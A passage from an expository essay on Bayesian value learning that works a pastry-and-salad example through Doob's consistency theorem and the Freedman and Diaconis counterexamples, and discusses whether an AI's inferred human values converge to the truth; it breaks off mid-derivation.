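# When an AI's learned beliefs about humans converge to the truth

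## How a machine infers what people want, and what it means for its beliefs to converge

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, statements or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. The usual argument for it starts from the fact that people are bad at writing down what they want. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A genie granted the wish as worded, and the king's food, water and daughter turned to gold as well.

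A value learner starts with many possible accounts of what people want, assigns each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it observes people. *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later expressed a similar idea as three principles, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) restates: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

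This only helps if the probabilities converge to the truth. Statisticians have worked on that problem since the 1940s, mostly without AI in mind. They have found that a learner with enough data becomes certain of the truth under some conditions and just as certain of something false under others.

### From choices to beliefs

A hypothesis here is a candidate description of a person's values. Formal models usually write it as a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person values them. Nobody can observe a reward function directly, so the learner also needs a human model, an assumed rule for how a person with given values would behave. For example, the learner can use a human model to predict how often someone will pick pastry at lunch from how much more they value pastry than salad. Observing the person's lunches can then support or undermine that prediction.

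Bayes' rule does the rest. The prior is the set of probabilities that the learner gives its hypotheses before seeing data. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives, by way of the human model, to the data observed. Multiply prior and likelihood for each hypothesis, rescale so that the results add up to 1, and the outcome is the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the update:

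posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

With only two hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Most of the field uses the same human model, or a close relative of it. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of an option's value times a rationality parameter b. For two options A and B, with values u_A and u_B, this comes to

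P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u_A − u_B)))

Only the difference in value matters, so adding the same amount to both options doesn't change the probability of choosing either one. When b = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As b grows, the person picks the better option more often.

Researchers use this rule partly for convenience, but there are also arguments for it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it as the distribution that assumes the least (the one with maximum entropy) about a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best available. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites experiments in which the rule predicted human actions well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that human errors are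 often systematic, as with framing effects and loss aversion, and that a model of random errors leaves these out.

### Pastry and salad

Suppose a person picks pastry over salad at 70% of lunches. With b = 1, the rule gives that rate if pastry is worth ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847 more than salad. Setting b to 1 fixes the unit, which has no meaning outside the model. A learner then compares two hypotheses. The first is that the person prefers pastry by 0.847, which makes the chance of pastry at any lunch 70%. The second is that the person prefers salad by 0.847, which makes that chance 30%.

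Each pastry multiplies the odds for the pastry hypothesis by 7/3, and each salad divides them by 7/3. After ten lunches with seven pastries, three of the multiplications have cancelled against the three divisions and four remain. The likelihood ratio is (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1. What the learner should then believe depends on where it started:

| Prior probability of "prefers pastry" | After 10 lunches, 7 pastries | After 20 lunches, 14 pastries | After 30 lunches, 21 pastries |
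|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 23% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A learner that starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the truth still comes to believe it within thirty lunches. But if the learner initially assigns the truth zero probability, no amount of evidence can change that, because each update multiplies the existing probability, and the result is always zero.

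The KL divergence measures the speed of this change. It is how much higher the log-likelihood of an observation is, on average, under the true distribution than under another, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Here it is 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847, or about 0.34 per lunch, so on average the odds grow by a factor of exp(0.34), about 1.4, every day.

### Where this happens in practice

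Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as a driver's route or a player's moves. In the Bayesian version that Bajgar and colleagues use, an action's value in the Boltzmann rule is the total reward a person can expect from taking it and then acting optimally, with later rewards discounted. Finding the full posterior this way takes a lot of computation. Their method handles grid worlds, a lunar lander, simulated highway driving and two Atari games, and it was the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. Much larger applications of IRL, such as route-finding in Google Maps, generally keep a single best-fitting reward function and drop the uncertainty.

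Developers of language models use comparisons instead. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how human annotators see two answers to the same query and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model on these picks and tune the language model towards answers that score well. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard reward model is a language model altered to output one number, and the Bradley-Terry model is the formula that links two scores to a human's pick. This formula is the two-option rule above with b = 1. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which selects the scores that make the recorded picks most probable and so gives a single estimate rather than a posterior.

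Jeon and colleagues treat both kinds of evidence as choices. A comparison is a choice between two options, while a demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have done. Switching a robot off is also a choice, to stop it rather than let it continue. The learner needs the correct set of options, and it may infer the wrong set when nobody lists them. For example, if the canteen runs out of salad every Friday and the learner's designers don't know this, the learner will treat each pastry chosen on a Friday as evidence that the person prefers pastry to salad.

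### What it means to converge

A more realistic learner would let the value difference be any number, rather than considering only two hypotheses, and would start with, say, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. As it observes more lunches, the posterior probability inside any interval around the true value of 0.847, however narrow, tends to 1. Statisticians call this posterior consistency.

The learner's belief converges almost surely, meaning with probability 1 under a stated distribution. Here that is the true distribution, in which every lunch is an independent draw with a 70% chance of pastry. An endless run of salads is conceivable but has probability zero. Anyone who writes "almost surely" has to name the distribution, because probability 1 under the learner's own prior is a different claim from probability 1 under the true distribution.

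Convergence can also be slow. Ten lunches give a fair idea of which food the person prefers. Estimating the size of the difference to within 0.1 either way, with 95% confidence and a prior that is nearly flat in that range, takes around 1,900 lunches, or more than five years of daily lunches.

The example relies on several features that a real case may lack. Suppose the designers were sure that nobody prefers salad, and gave prior probability only to positive differences. The negative numbers would then form a null set, a set of hypotheses with prior probability zero, although they make up half of all the candidates. The true difference for a person who prefers salad would lie outside the prior's support, which consists of the hypotheses whose every neighbourhood has positive prior probability.

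With b fixed at 1, the hypotheses are also identifiable, meaning that different hypotheses predict different data, so enough data can distinguish them. One of the hypotheses is true. This would be false if the person never had salad two days running, because the lunches would then not be independent and no value difference would describe how they arise. The hypothesis set would then be misspecified. Finally, a single number describes each hypothesis. A nonparametric model is a hypothesis set too rich to be described by finitely many numbers, such as the set of all probability distributions on the integers. With such a model, a learner's beliefs can fail to converge to the truth even if its prior excludes nothing.

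### Predictions, values and actions

People who write that a value learner "converges" may mean that its predictions of behaviour become accurate, that the values it infers become correct, or that the actions it takes based on those values become the right ones. These don't always happen together.

If the system orders this person's lunch and pastry really is worth 0.847 more, the best order is pastry every day. The person skips pastry at three lunches in ten, so this would improve on their own choices by about 0.25 per lunch on average. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, gives this kind of improvement as the reason to infer what people want. Imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that knows what people care about could exceed it.

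But perhaps the person values salad more and gives in to the smell of pastry at seven lunches out of ten. A human model that allows for temptation fits the record just as well, and its forecast of 70% pastry is just as accurate. Under that model, the system should order salad every day. A system that takes the choices at face value would order pastry every day, so the person would eat the wrong lunch 100% of the time instead of 70%. Correct predictions therefore do not imply correct values. Bajgar and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even in the limit of many demonstrations, so the problem is not limited to temptation or small samples.

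A system's actions can also become correct before its estimates of a person's values do. To order the food the person prefers, the system needs to know only which option they value more, and its estimate of how much more can stay vague for years. The size of the difference starts to matter once getting the pastry takes effort, such as a long walk in the rain. Shah lists two related hazards that arise when data and computing power are limited. A system may act on its inferred values before they have converged, and circumstances may change so that values inferred under the old ones no longer hold.

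### The claim that value learning converges "by construction"

In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Roger Dearnaley (2024) makes the hopeful argument that much of this will take care of itself if an AI begins close enough to wanting what people want. A basin of attraction is a region of starting points from which a process reaches the same end, as rain anywhere in a valley runs down to its river. Dearnaley argues that value learning has such a basin, so that an AI starting inside it will correct its remaining errors as it learns, and its designers need not get everything right on the first try. Dearnaley presents the observation as about a decade old and refers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

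A reader of the post asked how confident anyone could be of this. The reader worried that IRL still requires someone to specify how to interpret behaviour, and that flaws in that specification could do as much harm as flaws in a hand-written goal. Dearnaley replied in a comment that value learning converges to full alignment "by construction". Such an AI starts with the aim of acting in line with human values, some priors about them, and the recognition that it does not fully know what they are and must find out by approximately Bayesian learning. Convergence then follows "as usual for a Bayesian learning problem", so long as the priors are not "completely screwed up". Dearnaley added that language models already hold a great deal of detailed information about human values, which could supply the priors, and that training one approximates Bayesian learning fairly well.

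The lunch table makes this belief reasonable, since a prior of 1% on the truth had no lasting effect there. Dearnaley says convergence requires that the AI be willing to revise its goals, that the revisions aim at what humans want, and that they make net progress without leaving the basin. He also acknowledges in the same post that the Bayesian reasoning might fail to converge to the correct answer. He recommends giving the AI a basic knowledge of human cognitive biases from the start, because confusion about human mistakes is one of the likelier ways for the project to fail.

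It is also unclear what the learner should converge to. Sotala says in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, and Dearnaley accepts in a later post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), that a value learner needs one. In 2024, Dearnaley answered a similar doubt by arguing that the end point need not be unique. If there are two slightly different ways to be fully aligned, a system far from both can still move closer to both, and somebody has to choose between them only once the system is close.

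Designers can, at least in principle, build in the aim and the uncertainty. It is harder to ensure that the machine arrives at the right values, because that depends on how people behave and on whether the hypothesis set contains a true description of their behavior. The lunch learner arrived at them because the example was set up so that one of its two hypotheses was true, the person chose by the Boltzmann rule, and the lunches were independent. In the comment, Dearnaley treats convergence as the usual outcome for a Bayesian learner with a tolerable prior. The best mathematical support for calling it usual is a theorem of Joseph Doob.

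## Doob's theorem: why a Bayesian learner expects to find the truth

Doob presented the theorem at a small colloquium in Lyon in the summer of 1948. His lecture was about martingales, a kind of random process, and Bayesian learning was the second of two applications. According to *Doob at Lyon* (Locker, 2009), the only listener with questions afterwards was the statistician C. R. Rao, who asked whether the method could do without a prior. The printed lecture of 1949 gives little more than an outline of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) fills in the steps, and the statement below follows that version.

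### What the theorem guarantees

Each hypothesis h comes with a probability distribution P_h for a single observation, such as one lunch. Miller makes four assumptions.

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution, P_h, where h is the true hypothesis.
- The hypotheses are identifiable, so no two of them have the same distribution.
- The family is measurable. For any event A, such as "pastry", P_h(A) varies with h regularly enough that one can average it over the prior.
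- The hypotheses and the possible observations both form sets of a well-behaved kind (Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces). Numbers, finite lists of numbers and the probability distributions on the integers all qualify.

Then there is a set H₁ of hypotheses, with prior probability 1, such that the posterior is consistent at every member of H₁. If h is in H₁ and the data come from P_h, then for every neighbourhood B of h,

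posterior(B | first n observations) → 1 as n → ∞, almost surely under P_h.

The prior assigns probability 1 to the set H₁. For each fixed h in H₁, convergence has probability 1 under the true distribution P_h. Convergence can fail only for hypotheses outside H₁, which form a null set under the prior.

Miller also proves that the posterior mean of any numerical quantity with a finite average under the prior converges to the quantity's true value, again outside a null set. In the lunch example, the learner's posterior mean for the value difference converges to 0.847.

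The theorem assumes very little about the prior, which need not be smooth or spread out. It also covers hypotheses that no finite list of numbers could describe. Its weakness is that it doesn't identify the members of H₁.

### Why beliefs settle

The proof uses an imaginary experiment in which a hypothesis is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, and the data are then drawn from that hypothesis.

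A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything observed so far, equals the current value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the standard example. In the two-stage experiment, the posterior probability of any hypothesis is also a martingale.

Suppose the lunch learner gives equal probability to "prefers pastry" and "prefers salad". Its probability of pastry tomorrow is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%. A pastry would raise its belief in "prefers pastry" to 70%, and a salad would lower it to 30%. Its expected belief after tomorrow's lunch is therefore 50%, the same as today.

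This also holds when the learner is nearly sure. After ten lunches with seven pastries, its belief is about 97%. One more pastry would raise that to 98.6%, and a salad would lower it to 92.7%. Since the learner considers a pastry more than twice as likely as a salad, the weighted average is still about 97%.

The general reason is the law of total probability. If x runs over the possible next observations, then

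P(h | data) = sum over x of P(x | data) × P(h | data and x).

The left side is today's belief, and the right side is the expected value of tomorrow's belief. A learner that expects to become more confident tomorrow should be more confident already.

Doob had proved in 1940 that martingales of this kind converge with probability 1. A betting argument shows why. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the pastry hypothesis is true, and its price always equals the learner's current belief. A trader buys whenever the price is at or below 0.3 and sells once it reaches 0.6. Each completed round earns at least 0.3, and a ticket still held at the end loses at most 0.3. But nobody can make an expected profit by trading at fair prices, so the expected number of completed rounds is at most one. So with probability 1, the price doesn't swing between 0.3 and 0.6 forever. The same holds for every other pair of levels,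 so the price converges with probability 1.

This shows only that the belief approaches a limit, which is what the learner would believe after seeing the whole infinite record. The learner could still be uncertain then. If two hypotheses predicted the same lunches, for instance, the odds between them would stay at their prior value, and the belief would settle without getting closer to the truth.

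### Why they settle on the truth

The rest of the proof shows that an infinite record reveals the true distribution with probability 1. By the law of large numbers, the share of observations that fall in an event A tends to P_h(A) with probability 1. Miller uses the assumption of independent draws from one distribution for this step. In the lunch example, the long-run share of pastries reveals the true probability of pastry. Richer observations involve many events, but the probabilities of a countable collection of them (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) are enough to determine the whole distribution. The record reveals all of these probabilities together with probability 1, because countably many statements that each hold with probability 1 also hold together with probability 1.

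The infinite record thus determines the distribution P_h. By identifiability, no other hypothesis has the same distribution, so the record also determines h. We can therefore define a rule f that takes an infinite record and returns the hypothesis that generated it.

The hard part is to show that f is measurable, meaning that for any ordinary set of hypotheses, the set of records that f assigns to it has a well-defined probability. Otherwise f(data) would not count as known from the data in the technical sense that conditional expectations require. Miller relies on a theorem of Lusin, Souslin and Kuratowski that, in well-behaved spaces, if a measurable function is one-to-one on a measurable set, its inverse is measurable too. According to Locker, Doob found it "somewhat surprising" that the measurability of the rule f follows from his other assumptions.

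Let g be 1 for hypotheses inside some neighbourhood B and 0 for those outside it. The posterior probability of B tends to the expected value of g(h) given the whole record. The whole record determines h, so that expected value is g(h). The posterior probability of B therefore tends to 1 if the true hypothesis lies in B and to 0 if it doesn't.

So far, this holds with probability 1 in the two-stage experiment, where the truth is random. To get a result for individual truths, let fail(h) be the probability, under P_h, that the posterior does not converge as it should. The average of fail(h) over the prior is zero, and fail(h) is never negative, so it must be zero for every h outside a null set. Each neighbourhood may have a different null set, but Miller needs only countably many neighbourhoods, and the union of countably many null sets still has prior probability zero.

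Independence matters only because it ensures that the infinite record determines the hypothesis. *On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) proves a version for dependent data by assuming that some rule can recover the hypothesis from the infinite record. *On consistency of Bayesian parameter estimations* (Nurieva and Veretennikov, 2022) uses Doob's method for a class of ergodic Markov chains. In these processes, the next state depends only on the present one, and the long-run frequencies don't depend on the starting point. A person who never has salad two days running could fit such a model, if the designers included it among the hypotheses.

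Schwartz also extends the result from beliefs to decisions. If a learner always takes the action with the lowest expected loss under its posterior, then under fairly mild conditions on the loss, and again outside a null set of truths, its loss approaches the lowest achievable by knowing the truth. With the right human model, a system that orders lunch would eventually order as well as one that had known the person's values from the start.

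### When the hypotheses can be numbered

In one important case the exceptions are harmless. Suppose that the hypothesis set is countable and that the true hypothesis has positive prior probability. The average of fail(h) over the prior is then an ordinary sum:

sum over h of prior(h) × fail(h) = 0.

No term is negative, so each term is zero. If prior(h) is positive, then fail(h) is zero, and the posterior converges to the truth almost surely under the true distribution. A null set can't contain a hypothesis with positive prior probability.

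*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument in bounding the risk that an AI system's action causes harm. It adds that the true hypothesis is the single most probable one from some point on, though the theorem doesn't specify when that point comes.

The size of the prior on the truth affects only how long the learner takes to find it. At the lunch learner's average pace, overcoming prior odds of a trillion to one against the truth would take about 82 lunches. So Dearnaley's condition that the priors not be "completely screwed up" requires only that the prior on the truth not be zero here, as long as the other assumptions hold.

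This argument fails when there are uncountably many hypotheses. If the value difference can be any real number and the prior is a bell curve, each number has prior probability zero, including the true one, so the truth might belong to the null set. Bengio and colleagues give this as the reason their proof doesn't extend to uncountable sets.

### Computer programs as hypotheses

A countable set of hypotheses can still cover every pattern that a computer could generate. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over such a set in the 1960s. In the usual modern version, each hypothesis is a program that computes probabilities for the next observation from the earlier ones, and a program of length L bits has a prior weight of 2^(−L). The set is countable because each program is a finite string of symbols, and every program has positive weight. So if some program describes how a person behaves, the truth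 has positive prior probability, however long that program is. However, no computer can calculate the exact posterior.

These programs describe whole sequences, in which each observation may depend on everything before it. Doob's theorem for independent draws doesn't cover them in general, but a simple inequality shows that the learner's predictions converge. Let w be the prior weight of the true program. The learner's probability for any stretch of data is a sum over all programs, and the true program contributes one of the terms. So

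learner's probability of the data ≥ w × true probability of the data.

Taking logarithms shows that the true program's log-likelihood exceeds the learner's by at most ln(1/w), however much data arrives. Under the true distribution, the expected gap is the sum, over all observations, of the expected KL divergence between the true distribution of the next observation and the learner's prediction. This sum is therefore at most ln(1/w) even over an endless sequence, so the expected divergence per observation must shrink to zero.

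The inequality holds for any countable set of hypotheses. With a prior of 1% on the truth, the bound is ln(100), or about 4.6. Someone who always predicted from the wrong lunch hypothesis would lose that much in 14 lunches. For a program of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 693.

The probabilities of the hypotheses themselves may not converge to the truth. Bengio and colleagues construct an example with two theories that differ only about the first observation. Suppose the first observation has a 10% chance of being a 1 under the true theory and is certain to be a 1 under its rival, and every later observation is a fair coin toss under both. A learner that starts at 50% on each theory and sees a 1 drops to about 9% on the true one. It stays there because no later observation can distinguish the two, even though its predictions from the second observation onwards match the true probabilities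 exactly.

They also prove a limit on how bad this can get. For any number d between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − d under the true distribution, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below d times its prior probability. If d is 5% and the truth starts with a probability of 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that its probability never falls below 0.05%. Even then, the truth may never become the most probable hypothesis.

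The same problem arises with the person who values salad but gives in to the smell of pastry. If a program for that person and a program for a true pastry lover give the same probabilities for every lunch, a learner using Solomonoff's prior will make excellent predictions, but observing lunches will never change its relative odds for the two programs.

In his research notes *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008, still updated), Shalizi calls the concentration of the posterior "only a preliminary", because one also wants the predictions to converge.

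### How large the exceptional set can be

The opposite extreme from a countable set containing the truth is a prior that puts all its probability on a single wrong hypothesis. Miller takes this objection from a 1999 paper by Barron, Schervish and Wasserman. Suppose the designers are certain that everyone values pastry 0.847 more than salad. The theorem's assumptions can all hold, with H₁ containing only that hypothesis, but the theorem is then correct and useless, because everyone with any other preference belongs to the null set. The learner would go on ordering pastry for a person who had eaten only salad for thirty years.

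Even the first half of the proof can fail outside H₁. Suppose a learner gives 50% each to "prefers pastry" and "prefers salad" and nothing to indifference, and it observes a person who is indifferent. Pastry and salad are equally likely at each lunch, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. Bengio and colleagues use a case like this to show that the learner comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each wrong hypothesis, infinitely often. The learner had been certain that its beliefs would settle, but the betting argument behind that certainty relies on the data coming from the learner's own prior.

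Miller replies that a silly prior is a poor reason to dismiss the theorem, and that a well-chosen one makes the exceptional set very small. If finitely many numbers describe each hypothesis and the prior density is positive everywhere, a set of hypotheses has prior probability zero exactly when its volume is zero. For the value difference between two foods, the exceptions have total length zero on the number line. With fifty foods there are 49 value differences, and the exceptions have volume zero in 49-dimensional space.

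The same reasoning works for a countable collection of such spaces. Miller cites Nobile, who applied it in 1994 to mixture models with an unknown number of components. A value learner that did not know how many types of customer a canteen had could use a prior over such models.

I think this is a good defence of the theorem as a first check on a model, because few other results give so much for so little work. But a set of volume zero can still contain many hypotheses, and some of them may be of special interest. For example, people who are exactly indifferent between two foods form a set of volume zero among all possible people, as do people who don't care at all about some feature of their lunch.

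Schwartz gives an example in which the one exception is easy to find. Each observation is a number drawn uniformly from an interval that starts at 0. The interval ends at 1 if h = 1, and at 2/h if h is between 1 and 2. The prior is flat from 1 to 2, so it gives the single value h = 1 zero probability.

Suppose h = 1 is true, so every observation falls below 1. Of the other hypotheses, those with h just under 2 fit best, because their intervals end just above 1. The learner's average estimate of h is 1.83 after ten observations and 1.98 after a hundred, and it tends to 2, the far end of the range. Its predictions are still nearly right, since the interval for h = 1.98 ends at 1.01. Schwartz shows that maximum likelihood finds the truth here, and that the Bayesian learner would too if its prior gave h = 1 positive probability.

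A second example of Schwartz's has as many exceptions as there are real numbers, although their total length is zero. Both examples depend on sudden jumps in how the hypotheses relate to the data. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, note that in smooth models with finitely many dimensions, the posterior is consistent at exactly the hypotheses in the support of the prior. The lunch learner with a bell-shaped prior and b fixed at 1 therefore has no exceptions, and it will recognise an indifferent person. This conclusion requires smoothness and does not follow from Doob's theorem alone.

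In *Extending Doob's consistency theorem to nonparametric densities*, Lijoi, Prünster and Walker (2004) extend this type of result to much richer models, with priors over all probability densities. They argue that if every neighbourhood of every density has positive prior probability, consistency can fail only at "single densities", and they suggest that a Bayesian might regard such a failure as an irrelevant nuisance. Their condition prevents the exceptions from filling a whole neighbourhood, but it doesn't make them few or isolated. The fractions, for comparison, have total length zero on the number line, but every interval contains infinitely many of them.

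Miller concedes the main objection, that the theorem gives no way to tell whether a given hypothesis is an exception. How much this matters depends on whether the truth is random or fixed. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), calls Doob's result "completely satisfactory" if nature draws the truth at random from a known distribution. If the truth is fixed but unknown, and the prior is only a convenient tool for calculating estimates, one needs to know where the method fails.

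A company whose system learns the values of many separate users is closer to the first situation. Its prior can differ from the real distribution of users' values, as long as any set of values with prior probability zero also has probability zero among real users. Then, with probability 1, no user is an exception. A system that has to learn what humanity as a whole wants is in the second situation. There is only one humanity, and nobody drew its values from the designers' prior, so a designer who wants a guarantee needs it for that one case.

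Miller also grants that the theorem is less useful in infinite-dimensional models, which have no ordinary notion of volume by which to judge the exceptions small. Freedman showed in the same 1963 paper that the set on which a learner fails can be very large in such models, even when the learner's prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

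## The counterexamples of Freedman and Diaconis

If a learner observes only choices between pastry and salad, its posterior is consistent throughout the prior's support. Freedman proved in 1963 that this holds whenever the observations can take only finitely many values, but that it can fail when infinitely many are possible. In the simplest infinite case, an observation can be any positive whole number, which Diaconis and Freedman compare to rolling a die with infinitely many sides.

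Suppose the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, so the number 1 has probability 1/4 and each later number is three quarters as likely as the one before it. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, but whose posterior converges, almost surely under the true distribution, to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. The learner becomes certain that three quarters of all observations are 1s, although only about a quarter of those it has seen are.

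### Building the prior

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2017) describes Freedman's construction, in which the prior puts its probability on two infinite lists of hypotheses, one approaching the true distribution and the other a false one. Freedman chose the false list so that each hypothesis eventually becomes less probable than the next, which moves the learner's beliefs along the list towards the false distribution. The same happens along the true list, but its prior probabilities shrink so quickly that the whole list becomes less probable than the false one.

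For these two geometric distributions, a simpler prior has the same flaw. It puts half of its probability on the false distribution and spreads the other half over truncated copies of the truth. Copy m is the true distribution cut off after the number m and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1, and its prior probability is proportional to exp(−2^m). A neighbourhood of the truth restricts the probabilities of only finitely many numbers, so it contains every copy with a large enough m and therefore has positive prior probability.

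Copy m gives probability zero to every number above m, so the first such number rules it out permanently. The remaining copies fit the data much better than the false distribution, with a log-likelihood advantage of about 2 ln 3, or 2.2, per observation. But they are all far down the list, where the prior probabilities are tiny.

| Observations | Typical largest number so far | Log-likelihood advantage of the surviving copies | Log prior odds against them |
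|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 22 | about 250 |
| 100 | 16 | 220 | about 65,500 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2,200 | about 17 million |

More data makes the problem worse. With ten times as many observations, the evidence for the surviving copies grows tenfold, but the largest number also rises by about 8, which multiplies the log prior odds against those copies by about 256.

The posterior converges to the truth if the hypotheses stay the same but copy m has a weight proportional to 2^(−m). The log prior odds after 100 observations are then about 11 instead of 65,500. Kleijn notes that Freedman's example can be repaired in the same way, by putting more prior probability far down the true list.

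The simplified prior has only countably many hypotheses, but the learner can still fail to converge to the truth because the truth has prior probability zero. The truth is only a limit of hypotheses with positive probability, and it belongs to the null set on which Doob's theorem allows convergence to fail.

Freedman also proved, more generally, that if the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many numbers, then for any false distribution, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and still leads the learner to the false distribution. He attributes this to the learner having to draw conclusions about infinitely many numbers from data that, at any stage, cover only finitely many. A prior with a strong bias about the tail, meaning the probabilities of very large numbers, can then make the learner's conclusions arbitrarily wrong.

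### How common the failures are

Kleijn reports the objection that one must know the truth to construct the prior in this example. The example shows that an unlucky prior is possible, but gives no reason to expect one. Freedman answered in 1965 with a theorem about all combinations of a truth and a prior, again for observations that are positive whole numbers. He proved that the combinations for which the posterior is consistent form a set of the first category.

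A set of the first category is small in a topological sense. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with no points of the set. The whole numbers, for example, are nowhere dense on the number line. A set is of the first category if countably many nowhere dense sets cover it. The fractions are of the first category because there are countably many of them and each one alone is nowhere dense. A set can be small in this sense and still have probability 1, so Freedman's theorem does not imply that a prior somebody picks in practice will probably fail.

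For a typical combination, the learner never settles on an answer, even a wrong one. As the data accumulate, the expected posterior probability of any open region of hypotheses repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1. At other sample sizes, the same is true of a completely different region.

The proof starts from simple priors. Suppose that the truth gives positive probability to every whole number, and that the prior contains finitely many hypotheses. One of them, Q, is false but also gives positive probability to every whole number. Each of the others gives probability zero to some number. Each of those numbers eventually appears and eliminates its hypothesis, so after finitely many observations the learner is certain of Q.

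Such priors exist arbitrarily close to any prior. We can construct one by first approximating the original prior with a finite list of hypotheses. In each hypothesis, we choose a very large number that has almost no probability and reduce its probability to zero. We then add Q with a prior probability of, say, one in a trillion. The two priors give almost identical predictions for the next few observations, but the altered one leads to certainty in Q. Freedman showed that the failure occurs for all priors outside a set of the first category.

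Statisticians still disagree about what Freedman's 1965 theorem implies. Larry Wasserman wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013) that it "still remains adequately unanswered". Kleijn thinks the only justified conclusion is that Doob's theorem lacks a condition that non-Bayesians need, and points out that Schwartz had already found one by the time Freedman's theorem appeared. Both can be right, because the theorem shows that positive probability near the truth is far too weak a requirement on a prior but doesn't settle whether sensible people choose priors that meet a stronger one.

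### Priors that work for whole numbers

Freedman also found priors, called tail-free, that are consistent at every distribution on the whole numbers. The simplest one divides a stick of length 1, which stands for the total probability. The first piece is a random fraction of the stick, and its length is the probability of the number 1. The second piece is a random fraction of what remains, and its length is the probability of the number 2. This continues forever, and the fractions are independent.

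This independence protects the learner. The fraction for the number 5 is the probability that an observation is exactly 5, given that it is at least 5. Every observation of 5 or more is therefore like the toss of a coin with that bias, and observations below 5 are irrelevant to the fraction. The infinite problem splits into separate coin-tossing problems, and a learner solves each one as long as its prior doesn't exclude any bias.

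Designers who have opinions can keep most of them and still use a consistent prior. Diaconis and Freedman explain that a designer can choose almost any joint prior for the probabilities of, say, the first thousand numbers, and use stick-breaking only for the rest. Any prior has a consistent prior of this kind arbitrarily close to it. So every neighbourhood contains both consistent and disastrous priors, and they can differ only in details about which the designer has no opinion. Fabius (1964), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates*, extended most of Freedman's results from whole numbers to distributions on the interval from 0 to 1.

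The best-known tail-free prior is the Dirichlet prior. In its general form, the Dirichlet process, it has two ingredients. One is a distribution H, the designer's best guess. The other is a positive number α, the concentration, which measures how much the guess is worth in observations. After N observations, the learner's estimate is

estimate = α/(α + N) × H + N/(α + N) × observed frequencies.

With α = 10, the guess counts for half of the estimate after 10 observations and for 1% after about 1,000. For any fixed α, the guess's share shrinks to zero as observations accumulate, and the estimate converges to the truth.

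Small extensions of this prior can make the posterior inconsistent. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found that this can happen when a Dirichlet prior is mixed with a point mass, which is prior probability placed on a single distribution. Such priors resemble those Harold Jeffreys proposed for testing hypotheses, where a scientist gives some probability to an exact theory and spreads the rest over the alternatives. Mixing infinitely many Dirichlet priors can also make the posterior inconsistent, but it stays consistent if their concentrations are all below some fixed limit.

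### Learning how far to trust a guess

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, published by the statistician Antonio Linero in July 2026, describes a version of this failure that is easy to commit by accident. In it, a designer has a guess H but doesn't know how much to trust it. The natural Bayesian step is to give α a prior and estimate it from the data.

Suppose the system records the exact time at which a person sits down to lunch, and H is the designer's guess about how those times are distributed. The recorded times vary continuously, so no two are ever exactly equal. However, every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, meaning that it puts all its probability on a countable set of separate points. Repeated draws from such a distribution should produce exact ties. Under the model, the probability of seeing no ties among N observations is

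L(α) = α/α × α/(α + 1) × α/(α + 2) × … × α/(α + N − 1).

The probability of ten observations without a tie is 1 in 3.6 million when α = 1 and about 96% when α = 1,000. The absence of ties is therefore strong evidence for a large α, and a large α means that the learner should trust H. The lack of ties raises this trust even if the recorded times look nothing like H, for example if they all fall around two in the afternoon when H is concentrated around noon.

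Linero mentions an older special case, from a 1992 paper by Ferguson, Phadia and Tiwari, in which α is known. The prior puts half its probability on H itself and half on a Dirichlet process centred on H. If α is 1, ten observations without a tie favour H by 3.6 million to 1.

When α is unknown, the outcome depends on how quickly its prior falls off for large values. Write t for α/N, so that H has a share of t/(1 + t) in the estimate. For large N, the slope of ln L(α) at α = tN is close to

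1/t − ln(1 + 1/t).

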